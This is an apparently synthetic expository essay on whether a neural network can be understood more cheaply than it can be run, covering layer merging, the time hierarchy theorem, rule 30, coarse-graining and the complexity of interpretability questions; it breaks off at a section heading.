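# Whether a Neural Network Can Be Understood More Cheaply Than It Can Be Run, and Whether a Mind Can Fully Model Its Equal

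## What it means to run a network and to abstract it

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph or a numerical code for a piece of text, and outputs another list, such as a score for every word that might come next. The network's weights determine which output each input produces. These are numbers that a training procedure adjusts repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and they stay fixed after training. The networks behind chatbots have a great many weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

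A neural network's fixed weights determine what it will do on any input, but the usual way to find out is to run it. This leaves open whether someone could extract the operations that matter from the weights with less computation than running the network takes. A related question, not specific to machines, is whether one mind can fully model another of about the same power. People who disagree about either question are sometimes measuring different things, so it helps to specify how much computation a run takes and what "abstracting" a network could mean.

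### One run and its cost

A neural network computes in layers. A layer of width 1,000 takes in 1,000 numbers and outputs 1,000 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs (the first input times one weight, plus the second input times another, and so on). The layer therefore has 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, weights, which form a square table called a matrix. Networks usually apply a simple non-linear function between layers. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network that only alternates these two steps is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Running one input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

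A forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. An arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, so a pass takes about two FLOPs per weight. Language models process text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so their FLOPs are counted per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the count as 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N weights, plus a term for attention, the step that relates a token to the ones before it. A dense model uses every weight on every token, so one with 100 billion weights uses about 200 billion FLOPs per token.

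The attention term grows with the length of the text and stays small only while the text has fewer tokens than about twelve times the model's width. Epoch AI, a research group, includes requests of 128,000 tokens in its estimates for AI agents. At that length, the term would stay small only in a model wider than about 10,700. Many recent models are not dense, so Epoch AI counts only the active weights, at two operations each.

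Training a network takes more computation than running it. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a language model for code, derives a total of six FLOPs per weight for every training token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

### Four things to want from an abstraction

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out detail but still answers a stated set of questions about it. How much work it takes to produce one depends on the questions. Suppose a bank has a network that scores loan applications. A loan officer wants to know what score one particular application will get, which is a prediction on one input. A regulator wants to know what share of all applicants the network would reject, or how often it would reject someone with a spotless record. These are facts about its behaviour over many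 inputs, so no single score can settle them. The bank's engineers would like a shorter or faster program that gives the same scores, whether or not anyone understands it. A rejected applicant wants an explanation that a person can follow.

A method can succeed at one of these without achieving the others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, seeks facts about a network's behaviour over many inputs. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network is a formal object for an algorithm to read. It may be as large as the network and as hard for a human to understand.

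Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), wants an account of the network that a person can follow, and compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the machine instructions left when the readable source code is gone. Nobody can understand a network by going through all its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Compiled programs have just as many possible inputs, but programmers can understand them because the code is a finite description of the behaviour, as the weights are for a network. Olah argues that to read the weights, researchers must split the numbers passed between layers into parts they can understand separately, much as a programmer must work out which stretch of memory holds which variable. Many single neurons (individual outputs of a layer) are hard to understand this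 way because they respond to several unrelated things.

The comparison supports the claim that such an account is possible, but it provides little evidence about how much work producing one would take. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

### Cheaper than what?

The natural baseline for a single output is one forward pass, which is hard to beat. A method that reads every weight just once already takes half as many steps as the pass takes FLOPs.

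Questions about many inputs have a more generous baseline: as many runs as the question needs. The standard method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. In ARC's statement of the baseline, 1/ε² runs give an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the runs. Telling a yes-or-no network that answers yes 49% of the time from one that answers yes 50% of the time takes about 10,000 runs. If the behaviour in question turns up once in a million inputs, it takes a million runs to expect even one example. (ARC's alternative, a mechanistic estimate, deduces the average from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones.)

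The third baseline is the compute used to train the network. Training takes six FLOPs per weight for each token and running takes two, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as running the model on 30 trillion. An extraction that used as much compute as a billion one-token runs would be far too inefficient for predicting one token, but it would add only one part in 30,000 to the compute used for training. ARC's researchers would accept an extraction that took as much compute as training, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

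Extraction also happens only once, while the abstraction may be used many times. Suppose extraction takes E units of work, each use of the abstraction takes u, and each run of the original network takes r. If u is less than r, the work saved equals the work of extraction after E/(r − u) uses. Otherwise, the abstraction never saves work.

### Ten layers into one

There is a case in which extraction works perfectly. Take a network with ten layers of width 1,000 and no non-linear functions between them, so that every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. It has 10 million weights, and one input costs 10 million multiplications. (Additions roughly double every figure here and change none of the comparisons.)

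Multiplying by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. A single matrix can therefore replace all ten. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the "product matrix". With the schoolbook method, each of the million entries in the product of two matrices takes 1,000 multiplications, or 1 billion in total. Combining ten matrices takes nine such products, or 9 billion multiplications. After that, each input takes 1 million multiplications instead of 10 million.

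So the merger takes as many multiplications as 900 runs and saves 9 million per input, which means it breaks even after 1,000 inputs. It is wasteful for a single input, but over a million inputs it cuts the total number of multiplications almost tenfold. The break-even point equals the network's width and doesn't depend on its depth, so it would still be 1,000 inputs with a hundred layers.

Other questions about the same network take different amounts of computation. Its average output over any collection of inputs equals its output on the average input, so finding the average output over a billion inputs takes one run instead of a billion. The merger gives a person who wants to understand the network a table of a million numbers, which is shorter than ten such tables but hardly explains how the network works.

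Faster matrix multiplication reduces the work of merging two layers of width 1,000, but not below the work of running them once. Strassen's method repeatedly halves the matrices and needs seven smaller products at each halving instead of the schoolbook method's eight, which brings the merger down to about 282 million multiplications. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the work need grow only slightly faster than the width to the power 9/4, compared with the cube of the width for the schoolbook method. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) explain the proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* and extend it to every number system with the usual four operations. In November OpenAI proved that no exact method can improve on that exponent. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (2026), also reports a minimum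 for each width n, equal to half of n^(9/4). At width 1,000 the minimum is about 2.8 million multiplications, while running both layers once takes 2 million. Even a method that reached this minimum would not save work overall until the third input.

That lower bound applies to methods that must work for any two matrices. Merging layers whose matrices have a known structure can take far fewer multiplications. For example, if all the non-zero weights lie on the diagonal, merging two layers takes 1,000 multiplications. Much of the disagreement is about whether trained weights have a useful kind of structure.

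Checking a merger takes less computation than making one, provided the checker tolerates a small risk of error. The checker feeds a random list of zeros and ones through the two original layers and through the merged matrix, then compares the outputs. A wrong merger passes one such trial at most half the time, so it passes twenty with a probability below one in a million. Twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, proved that a check that never errs needs work of the same order as the multiplication itself, growing as the width to the power 9/4.

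Engineers do merge matrices in working language models. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which it would have to expand again for each new token. To avoid this, the software that serves the model multiplies the expanding matrices into their neighbours once, when it loads the model, as Epoch AI describes. The attention step then takes roughly four times the FLOPs of an ordinary design of the same shape, because the merged matrices work on longer lists of numbers. Merging is still worthwhile because moving data out of memory delays the chips more than arithmetic does. FLOPs are therefore a convenient but incomplete measure of the computing resources a model uses.

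### What a non-linear function does to the shortcut

Restoring ReLU between the layers makes the merger fail. For example, a network might have one input, x, two middle neurons that compute x and −x, and an output layer that adds them. Without ReLU, the output is x − x, which is zero for every input, and the merged matrix is correctly a single zero. With ReLU, the first neuron passes on x only when x is positive and the second passes on −x only when x is negative, so the output is the absolute value of x, but the merged matrix still gives zero. The shortcut for averages also fails. The inputs −1 and 1 average to 0, for which the network outputs 0, but its average output on the two inputs is 1.

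The same thing happens in real networks. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, partly by multiplying adjacent weight matrices as if the non-linear functions weren't there. This often helped. For example, it showed that a neuron that seemed to combine several detectors of black-and-white against colour in fact detects an absence of colour at the centre of its patch. But the method was misleading for neurons that detect boundaries. These respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction, so a fine-texture neuron two layers back excites them in some images and inhibits them in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied-out weights, and the earlier neuron appears to have no influence.

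A ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as the same neurons stay on and the rest stay off, and its layers can then be merged into one matrix. But the ten-layer example would have 9,000 neurons between its layers, and so up to 2^9000 on/off settings. Many never occur, but each one that does needs its own matrix, and the ordinary way to find out which setting an input produces is to run the network on it.

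Engineers who want the speed of merged layers first remove some of the non-linear functions. *From Deep to Shallow* (Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) starts from image networks in which another method has already removed the least useful ones. Plain layers can then be merged exactly. For many of the convolutional layers common in image networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position, no exact formula exists, so the paper's method trains a replacement layer to imitate the old ones. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, this saved 30 milliseconds per run on a Raspberry Pi 5, and accuracy went from 74.93% to 75.08%. The training involved running the original network on a great deal of data, and the resulting network computes a slightly different function. Non-linear functions prevent the easy shortcut of merging layers directly, but this doesn't rule out other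 shortcuts.

### What "fully" asks of a mind

Two minds are "equally capable" here if they have about the same computing power and the same skill in using it. Computing power matters because a mind with a thousand times as much as another could simulate the other and have plenty left over.

"Fully" modeling an equal can mean at least three things: storing a complete copy of it, predicting everything it does, or understanding why it does it. Consider two identical chess programs on identical computers. Either can hold a full copy of the other, since that takes only storage, but the copy predicts nothing until something runs it. Predicting every move correctly is harder, because if the opponent uses all of its allotted time, a program that runs the copy to the end has no time left for its own move. Understanding the reasons for moves is a separate task from predicting them. A human commentator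 may see that a player gave up a pawn to open a line for the rook, yet have no idea which move comes next. A program that ran the copy and read off the move would predict it perfectly without learning the reasons for it.

### The main positions

Some argue that many computations have no shortcut, so no way of finding out what they do takes less work than running them. Others argue that even if a network has an explanation, finding it can take far more computation than running the network. ARC is the most hopeful, and conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a paper from ARC, achieves more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks with random weights, without running them. ARC also concedes that, in the worst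 case, obfuscation would defeat anyone who sees only the finished weights. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals nothing useful. ARC's researchers hope to get around this by watching the training. The case against a mind fully modelling its equal is partly that it has too few computational resources, and partly a diagonal argument that for any predictor, one can build a system that consults it and does the opposite. The reply is that a model can be useful without being complete, because a mind can predict its equal correctly often enough by coarse-graining, which replaces detailed states with fewer, broader ones.

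## The case that running a computation is the cheapest way to know what it does

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so the layers have to be computed in order. Getting the final output without the steps in between requires some regularity that makes those steps unnecessary, like the one that lets a single matrix replace ten linear layers. People who think running a network takes the least computation believe such regularities are the exception. Their case rests partly on a theorem from 1965 and partly on conjectures, some of which most computer scientists think are probably true.

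### A program that does the opposite

No predictor can take the text of a program and an input, and always output the program's yes-or-no answer in at most a tenth as many steps as the program would take. This is true even if the predictor only has to work on programs that eventually halt. Anyone who had such a predictor could use it to build a program that it gets wrong.

Call that program Contrary. Its input has two parts, the text of some program p and a number n, and it works as follows.

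1. It runs the predictor on the question of what p outputs when p's own input is the text of p and the number n. It counts the predictor's steps as it goes.
2. If the predictor outputs an answer within n steps, Contrary outputs the opposite answer.
3. If n steps go by without an answer, Contrary stops the predictor and outputs "no".

Contrary always halts. Suppose that, because of the counting, it takes three steps for each step of the predictor, plus a fixed number to start. Then for large n it halts within 4n steps.

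Now let p be Contrary itself. Contrary halts within 4n steps, so the predictor must output Contrary's answer within a tenth of that, or 0.4n steps. That is inside the limit of n, so Contrary gets to step 2 and outputs the opposite of whatever the predictor has just output. The predictor is therefore wrong about Contrary, although by assumption it is right about every program that halts. (If the counting took more than three steps at a time, the same argument would still rule out a predictor with a big enough speed advantage.)

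Step 3 needs the limit because a predictor could otherwise run forever when given Contrary. Contrary would then run forever too, and there would be no wrong prediction. The limit also shows why the argument doesn't rule out plain simulation. If the predictor just runs Contrary step by step, the n steps pass, Contrary outputs "no", and a little later the simulation correctly outputs "no" as well, but it is no faster than the program.

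Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, used the same trick to prove what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. Their machines print endless sequences of zeros and ones, and a time limit T(n) is the number of steps a machine may use to print the first n digits. They describe a device that works through a list of all the machines that keep to T. It simulates each one until it reaches the digit that the device must print next, and then prints the opposite digit. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence that a machine can print within T. The device needs more time than T, because simulating machines of every design on one fixed design can square the number of steps. The theorem therefore requires a gap between time limits. If T² becomes negligible next to a longer limit U as n grows, then some sequence can be printed within U but not within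 T. For example, some machine can print a sequence in n⁵ steps that no machine can print in n². A year later Hennie and Stearns reduced the simulation's slowdown from a square to a logarithmic factor.

Speedups by a constant factor are still possible. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that for any machine there is another that prints the same sequence in half the steps. The new machine packs two symbols into one and does in a single step what the old machine did in two. This doesn't help the predictor, because each machine needs its own custom-built replacement, and each step of the replacement does more. A count of steps therefore means little until someone fixes how much a step can do.

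### Circuits and waiting

Using more processors might speed up a computation even when a cleverer algorithm wouldn't. The standard test case is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit on a given input. A circuit is a set of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) wired together without loops. One processor can solve the problem by working through the gates in order. It is not known whether a large number of processors could always solve it in far fewer rounds than there are gates in the longest chain. For a circuit of a million gates, "far fewer" would mean roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is about 20, or a fixed power of that logarithm.

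Most complexity theorists think there is no large parallel shortcut for evaluating all circuits, because the circuit value problem (computing a circuit's output from its inputs) is "P-complete". Any computation that finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps can be converted into a circuit in which one layer of gates computes the contents of the computer's memory after the first step, the next layer computes the contents after the second, and so on. This conversion is easy to do in parallel, so a large parallel shortcut for all circuits would also work for every such computation, including those in which each step seems to depend on the one before. Nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible.

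The same problem applies to neural networks, because a suitable choice of weights can turn a network into any circuit. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − x is a NOT gate. (The constant 1 is an extra input that never changes.) A large parallel shortcut for all networks would therefore also be a shortcut for all circuits.

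How much this matters for real networks depends on how deep they are. The ten-layer network of width 1,000 is already very parallel. With enough processors, each layer needs one round of multiplications, ten rounds to add up a thousand products in pairs, and one for ReLU. A pass of about 20 million operations therefore finishes in about 120 rounds, which leaves little waiting to remove. There is more to remove when a chatbot writes 10,000 tokens, since each token depends on the ones before it. But P-completeness concerns elapsed time, while most of the comparisons here concern total arithmetic, and a parallel method that halved the waiting could easily do more arithmetic in total.

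### Rule 30

Contrary is a program built specifically to be hard to predict. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes the much broader claim that computations with no shortcut are everywhere, even among the simplest programs.

Wolfram's examples are elementary cellular automata. Each has a row of black and white cells and a fixed rule that determines a cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these conditions held in the previous row: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. If the first row is endless and white except for one black cell, the column starting at that cell runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no visible pattern after that. The obvious way to find the nth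 cell of the column takes on the order of n² cell updates, because the pattern spreads one cell further in each direction with every row.

*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 in total for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. A closely related automaton, rule 150, has a shortcut. If black is 1 and white is 0, rule 30 adds the three old cells p, q and r and the product qr, then keeps the remainder after division by two. Rule 150 does the same without the product. In the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, the colour of the nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an odd or an even number of zeros. Finding the billionth cell therefore means checking a 30-digit binary number instead of computing a billion rows. The single non-linear term in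 rule 30, qr, prevents this particular shortcut, much as ReLU between linear layers prevents them from being combined into one.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after n steps with significantly less work than going through the n steps. He strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible but has no proof. He credits Erica Jen with proving in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, which leaves open whether the centre column alone might. That column hasn't repeated in its first billion cells, statistical tests found no pattern, and an attempt to train a neural network on the problem failed. These failures are some evidence, but only about the methods that Wolfram tried.

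Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can, as Coleman recounts in a student project at Whitman College. So no algorithm can answer every question about what rule 110 eventually does. But Wolfram points out that universality only guarantees that suitable starting rows exist. It doesn't settle how long it takes to predict what any particular row leads to. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is as powerful as rule 110, is a conjecture.

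Irreducibility is hard to define. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) found no robust formal definition and offered one: a function f is irreducible if nobody can compute f(n) without following roughly the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). The idea still matters because it covers a case that the hierarchy theorem doesn't. Complexity classes describe how the work grows over an infinite range of inputs. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that Wolfram's question still makes sense for one machine and one fixed starting state, which is closer to the situation of someone with a single trained network.

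For small enough machines, checking every competitor can prove that a computation has no shortcut. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram ran all 4,096 Turing machines (simple models of a computer, each with a head that moves along a tape) that have two internal states and two symbols. Of these, 2,017 halt on every input, and together they compute 189 different functions. Eight of the functions take at least about 2n² steps in the worst case, on inputs of n binary digits, on every machine of this size that computes them. This proof doesn't rule out a shortcut that uses a larger machine.

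The same survey shows that a long and busy computation can still have a shortcut. The slowest machines in the survey that always halt take exponentially many steps. On a 20-digit input, two of them can take about four million steps, working through something like a binary counter, only to output the number they started with. Another machine gets the same result in one step by leaving its input unchanged.

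### One network is not a family of programs

The hierarchy theorem is solid, but it is a theorem about all programs at once. It rules out a predictor that is never wrong about any of them. It doesn't rule out one that is right about every program people care about, and a network trained to score loan applications has no copy of its predictor inside it to contradict. (The case of two minds that can each model the other is different, since there the contradiction arises more naturally.)

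The theorem is also about the worst case. The device that Hartmanis and Stearns describe needs to differ from each fast machine in only one digit, and it prints zeros until it reaches that digit. A fast machine must therefore get at least one digit wrong, but the proof gives no reason to expect frequent errors.

A trained network with a fixed input size has finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could list every answer in a table and look them up. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that changing finitely many digits of a sequence never makes it harder in their sense, because a machine can keep those digits in memory. Wolfram concedes that a big enough Turing machine can likewise contain a table for any number of cases, and that the difficulty of computing those cases is then "rather moot". In practice, the table wouldn't save any work. A network that reads images of 784 black or white points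 has about 10^236 possible inputs, and filling in the table would mean running the network on all of them. But because such a table is possible in principle, the hierarchy theorem by itself can't establish that any particular network has no shortcut. That would require an argument about the network's own weights.

### Asking a coarser question

The more useful reply is that people rarely want every detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether the 256 elementary rules could be predicted in less detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a projection, which assigns each possible block a single new cell. The projection counts as a coarse-graining if, for some other automaton and every starting row, running the original for N steps and then projecting gives exactly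 the same row as projecting first and then running the new automaton for one step. They excluded projections that give every block the same colour, because these always meet the condition but give no information about the original.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from each of the four classes Wolfram had used to sort automata by how complex they look.

Rule 146, whose pattern looks random, is the best example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Grouping the cells into blocks of three, and treating a block as black only when all three of its cells are black, gives a new automaton, rule 128, in which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This works because three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row above, those only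 from seven, and so on, which can be checked by hand. Black regions therefore shrink from both ends. Predicting whether a given block will be solid black after three million steps only requires checking whether about six million cells around it in the starting row are all black, while running rule 146 that far would take about nine trillion cell updates.

The coarse picture discards every difference among the other seven kinds of block, which all become white. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of loss. Some details die out, so two blocks that differ only in those details soon lead to the same future, and merging them makes no difference in the long run. Other details greatly affect the future. In rule 146, swapping one of the "white" blocks for another can change the pattern over an area that keeps growing, but none of those changes ever show up in the coarse picture. Only losses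 of this second kind can turn a complicated automaton into a simple one.

Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives a more familiar example. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is free. Coarse-graining replaces each block of two cells with one cell in one of three colours, for no cars, one car or two. The coarse automaton shows where the traffic jams are and how they move, but it no longer records which of the two spaces a lone car occupies. That is enough detail to plan a journey, but not to locate a particular car.

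The 240 successes are less impressive than they sound, because some of the coarse questions have dull answers. Rule 110 is universal, but it can be coarse-grained to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 never produces the block white, black, white, black, white, so a projection that marks this block black and every other block white gives only white cells after the first step. The 2006 paper calls this result trivial. It also gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours whose inventors had left some of its behaviour unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their old colour, and grouping cells in blocks of two then gave a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. This automaton correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure but misses everything more complicated.

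The 16 failures are rules 30 (Wolfram's favourite example), 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that these searches had failed only for lack of computing power, and gave numerical evidence that almost all automata have some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, though often a trivial one. They had tried every two-colour projection for blocks of up to four cells. A block of N cells has 2^(2^N) such projections, which is 65,536 for four cells and about 3 × 10^38 for seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a method that abandons a projection as soon as part of it fails, and reached blocks of seven on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules. Even with their method, the work grew roughly tenfold for each cell added to the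 block, so a coarse description that takes very little computation to use can still take a great deal to find.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and calls Wolfram's message misleading, arguing that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is a gas, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure follows a simple law. The argument seems half right to me. The law makes the pressure easy to predict, but predicting where one molecule will be in a minute is a different problem, and it remains as hard as before.

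Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of rule 30's billionth centre cell from a given starting row, but a short proof shows that exactly half of all possible starting rows make that cell black. Under rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. So changing the starting cell a billion places to the left of the centre changes the cell a billion minus one places to the left in the next row, and so on until the change reaches the centre. The starting rows therefore form pairs that differ only in that starting cell, with one row in each pair producing black and the other white. This gives an exact average over all inputs without running the automaton, even though every attempt to coarse-grain rule 30 has failed.

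The bank's loan officer therefore has no general shortcut to an exact score, and would need to find something special about that network's weights to get one. The theorem, the circuit conjecture and Wolfram's examples don't rule out answering the regulator's question about the share of rejections with little computation, but they don't provide a way to do it either.

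## The case that explaining a network can cost far more than running it

Suppose a loan officer uses a neural network to score applicants, which takes one forward pass per applicant. An applicant who is rejected might ask which details on the form were enough to cause the rejection, whatever the others had been. Running the network once more can't answer this, because the question covers every combination of the other details, and 30 yes-or-no details have about a billion combinations. Proponents of this position accept that running a network is easy. They argue that questions about why it acts as it does belong to harder classes of problems, and they have proofs for many of these questions.

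### Hard to find, and sometimes hard to check

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that someone can check efficiently. "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most three details?" is an example, because anyone given the changes can confirm that they work by running the network once, though finding them may be much harder. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it, and the known methods take exponentially many steps in the worst cases.

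The class coNP instead contains questions for which every "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. One example is "Would these three details lead to rejection whatever the others were?", since a single approved form with the same three details proves that the answer is "no".

The next level up is a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions about whether some choice works in every possible case. An example is "Are there three details that would lead to rejection whatever the others were?" Even someone who guessed the right three details would still have to settle a coNP question. Formally, Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the checker could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

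### A network with four inputs

A very small loan network illustrates such a search. It has four yes-or-no inputs: a steady job, a clean credit record, a house and insurance. One of its two middle neurons computes ReLU(job + record − 1), which is 1 only if the applicant has both. The other computes ReLU(house + insurance − 1). The network approves the loan if the two outputs add up to at least 1.

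An applicant with a job and a house, but no clean record and no insurance, gets 0 from both neurons and is rejected. The smallest set of details that guarantees this rejection is the lack of a clean record and the lack of insurance. Each sets one neuron to 0, so the applicant is rejected with or without a job or a house. No smaller set is enough. The empty set fails because some applicants get loans. Lacking only a clean record doesn't guarantee rejection, because an applicant with a house and insurance still gets the loan, and lacking only insurance doesn't either, because a job and a clean record are enough. Nor does having a job or having a house guarantee rejection.

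With 60 details instead of four, there are about six million sets of five or fewer. Checking one set of five by running the network on every combination of the other 55 details would take 2^55 runs, or about 36 quadrillion. Nobody needs to do this for the small network, because the answer is visible in its weights. The question is whether some method finds such shortcuts in every network.

### Three kinds of model

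In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard four such questions are for decision diagrams, perceptrons and MLPs with ReLU. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice along a path. A perceptron is a network with no middle layers that outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

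| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs fix the output? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs fix the output? | NP-complete | efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

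(#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. Most theorists think its hardest problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.)

A perceptron is easy to explain because each input changes the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. You can find the k inputs that do most to fix an output by sorting the inputs by how much they move the total towards that output and taking the top k. In an MLP, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. MLPs can also compute any logical formula, so problems known to be hard for formulas can be restated as questions about MLPs.

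A person can follow a decision diagram from top to bottom, yet finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes its output is NP-complete, even for a simple decision tree. *ExplAIner* (2026), which develops a language for asking questions about classifiers, includes an even harder question about decision trees. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no efficient method could compute the answers, even with instant answers to NP questions. This kind of hardness is therefore not unique to neural networks, and the shortest explanation can still be hard to find for a model that people find readable.

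All these hardness results hold even for MLPs with a small, fixed number of layers, so making an MLP shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Depth does seem to make things worse, though. Barceló and colleagues proved that, when the weights have few digits, the question about changing k inputs is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. Their result uses a finer scale of difficulty and assumes that its levels are distinct.

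In the last row of the table, the regulator asks what share of applicants the network rejects. For the four-input network, the answer is 9 out of 16. For a large MLP, computing the exact number is intractable, and Barceló and colleagues found that no efficient method is likely to get within a small percentage of the true number of approvals in every case. Sampling still estimates the rejection rate well, however many inputs there are. But it won't distinguish a network that approves one form in a quintillion from one that approves none, which a method that guaranteed a small percentage error would have to do.

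Accepting an approximate answer to the applicant's question doesn't help much either. One could ask for a small set of details that fixes the output with, for example, 95% probability, and accept a set somewhat larger than necessary. But Wäldchen explains in *Interactive Classification 5* that no efficient method can guarantee even this for two-layer networks unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. If the form has d details, an efficient method might return a set almost d times as large as the smallest one, and even the whole form is at most d times as large. Blanc and colleagues found an efficient method that succeeds with high probability on a randomly chosen input, but Wäldchen notes that its sets are usually too large to be useful.

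### Searching inside the network

So far the explanations have consisted of inputs. Researchers who study the inside of a network want to know which neurons produce a given behaviour, and they call a connected group of such neurons a "circuit" (unlike the logic-gate circuits described earlier). Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find various kinds of circuits in MLPs.

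The basic kind is a sufficient circuit, which still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are set to zero. Deciding whether there is one with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete if it only has to work on a single known input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work on every input. Several related searches are also NP-hard:

- finding a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output, or whose outputs can be held at a set value to change it
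- finding a small group that carries the behaviour over when someone copies its activity from one input to another
- finding a small group that overlaps with every sufficient circuit

Adolfi and colleagues tried two standard ways of making hard problems manageable. The first was approximation. They considered five types, such as accepting a circuit that exceeds the minimum size by a fixed number of neurons, or using a method that is occasionally wrong, and ruled out all five for finding the smallest sufficient circuit. The second was to look for a method whose running time is exponential only in some quantity that stays small in practice. For sufficient circuits, they tried the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight, and the size of the circuit itself. Under standard assumptions, the search remains intractable even when all of these are small.

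Some more modest searches are tractable. One is finding neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another. Another is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If neurons are removed one by one in some order, a single removal must break the network, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Testing the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains a break, and so on, finds such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests.

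The result can contain many useless neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The first component computes x₂, the next two each compute x₁, the next two each compute whether exactly one of the inputs is 1, and the last is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, which always equals x₂ because the other components cancel out. The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, and so do the first three. Removing any one of those three breaks the circuit, so a search that only tries single removals stops there, even though the first component alone is enough.

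A widely used automated method removes one component at a time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the network on new inputs.

### Some inputs or all of them

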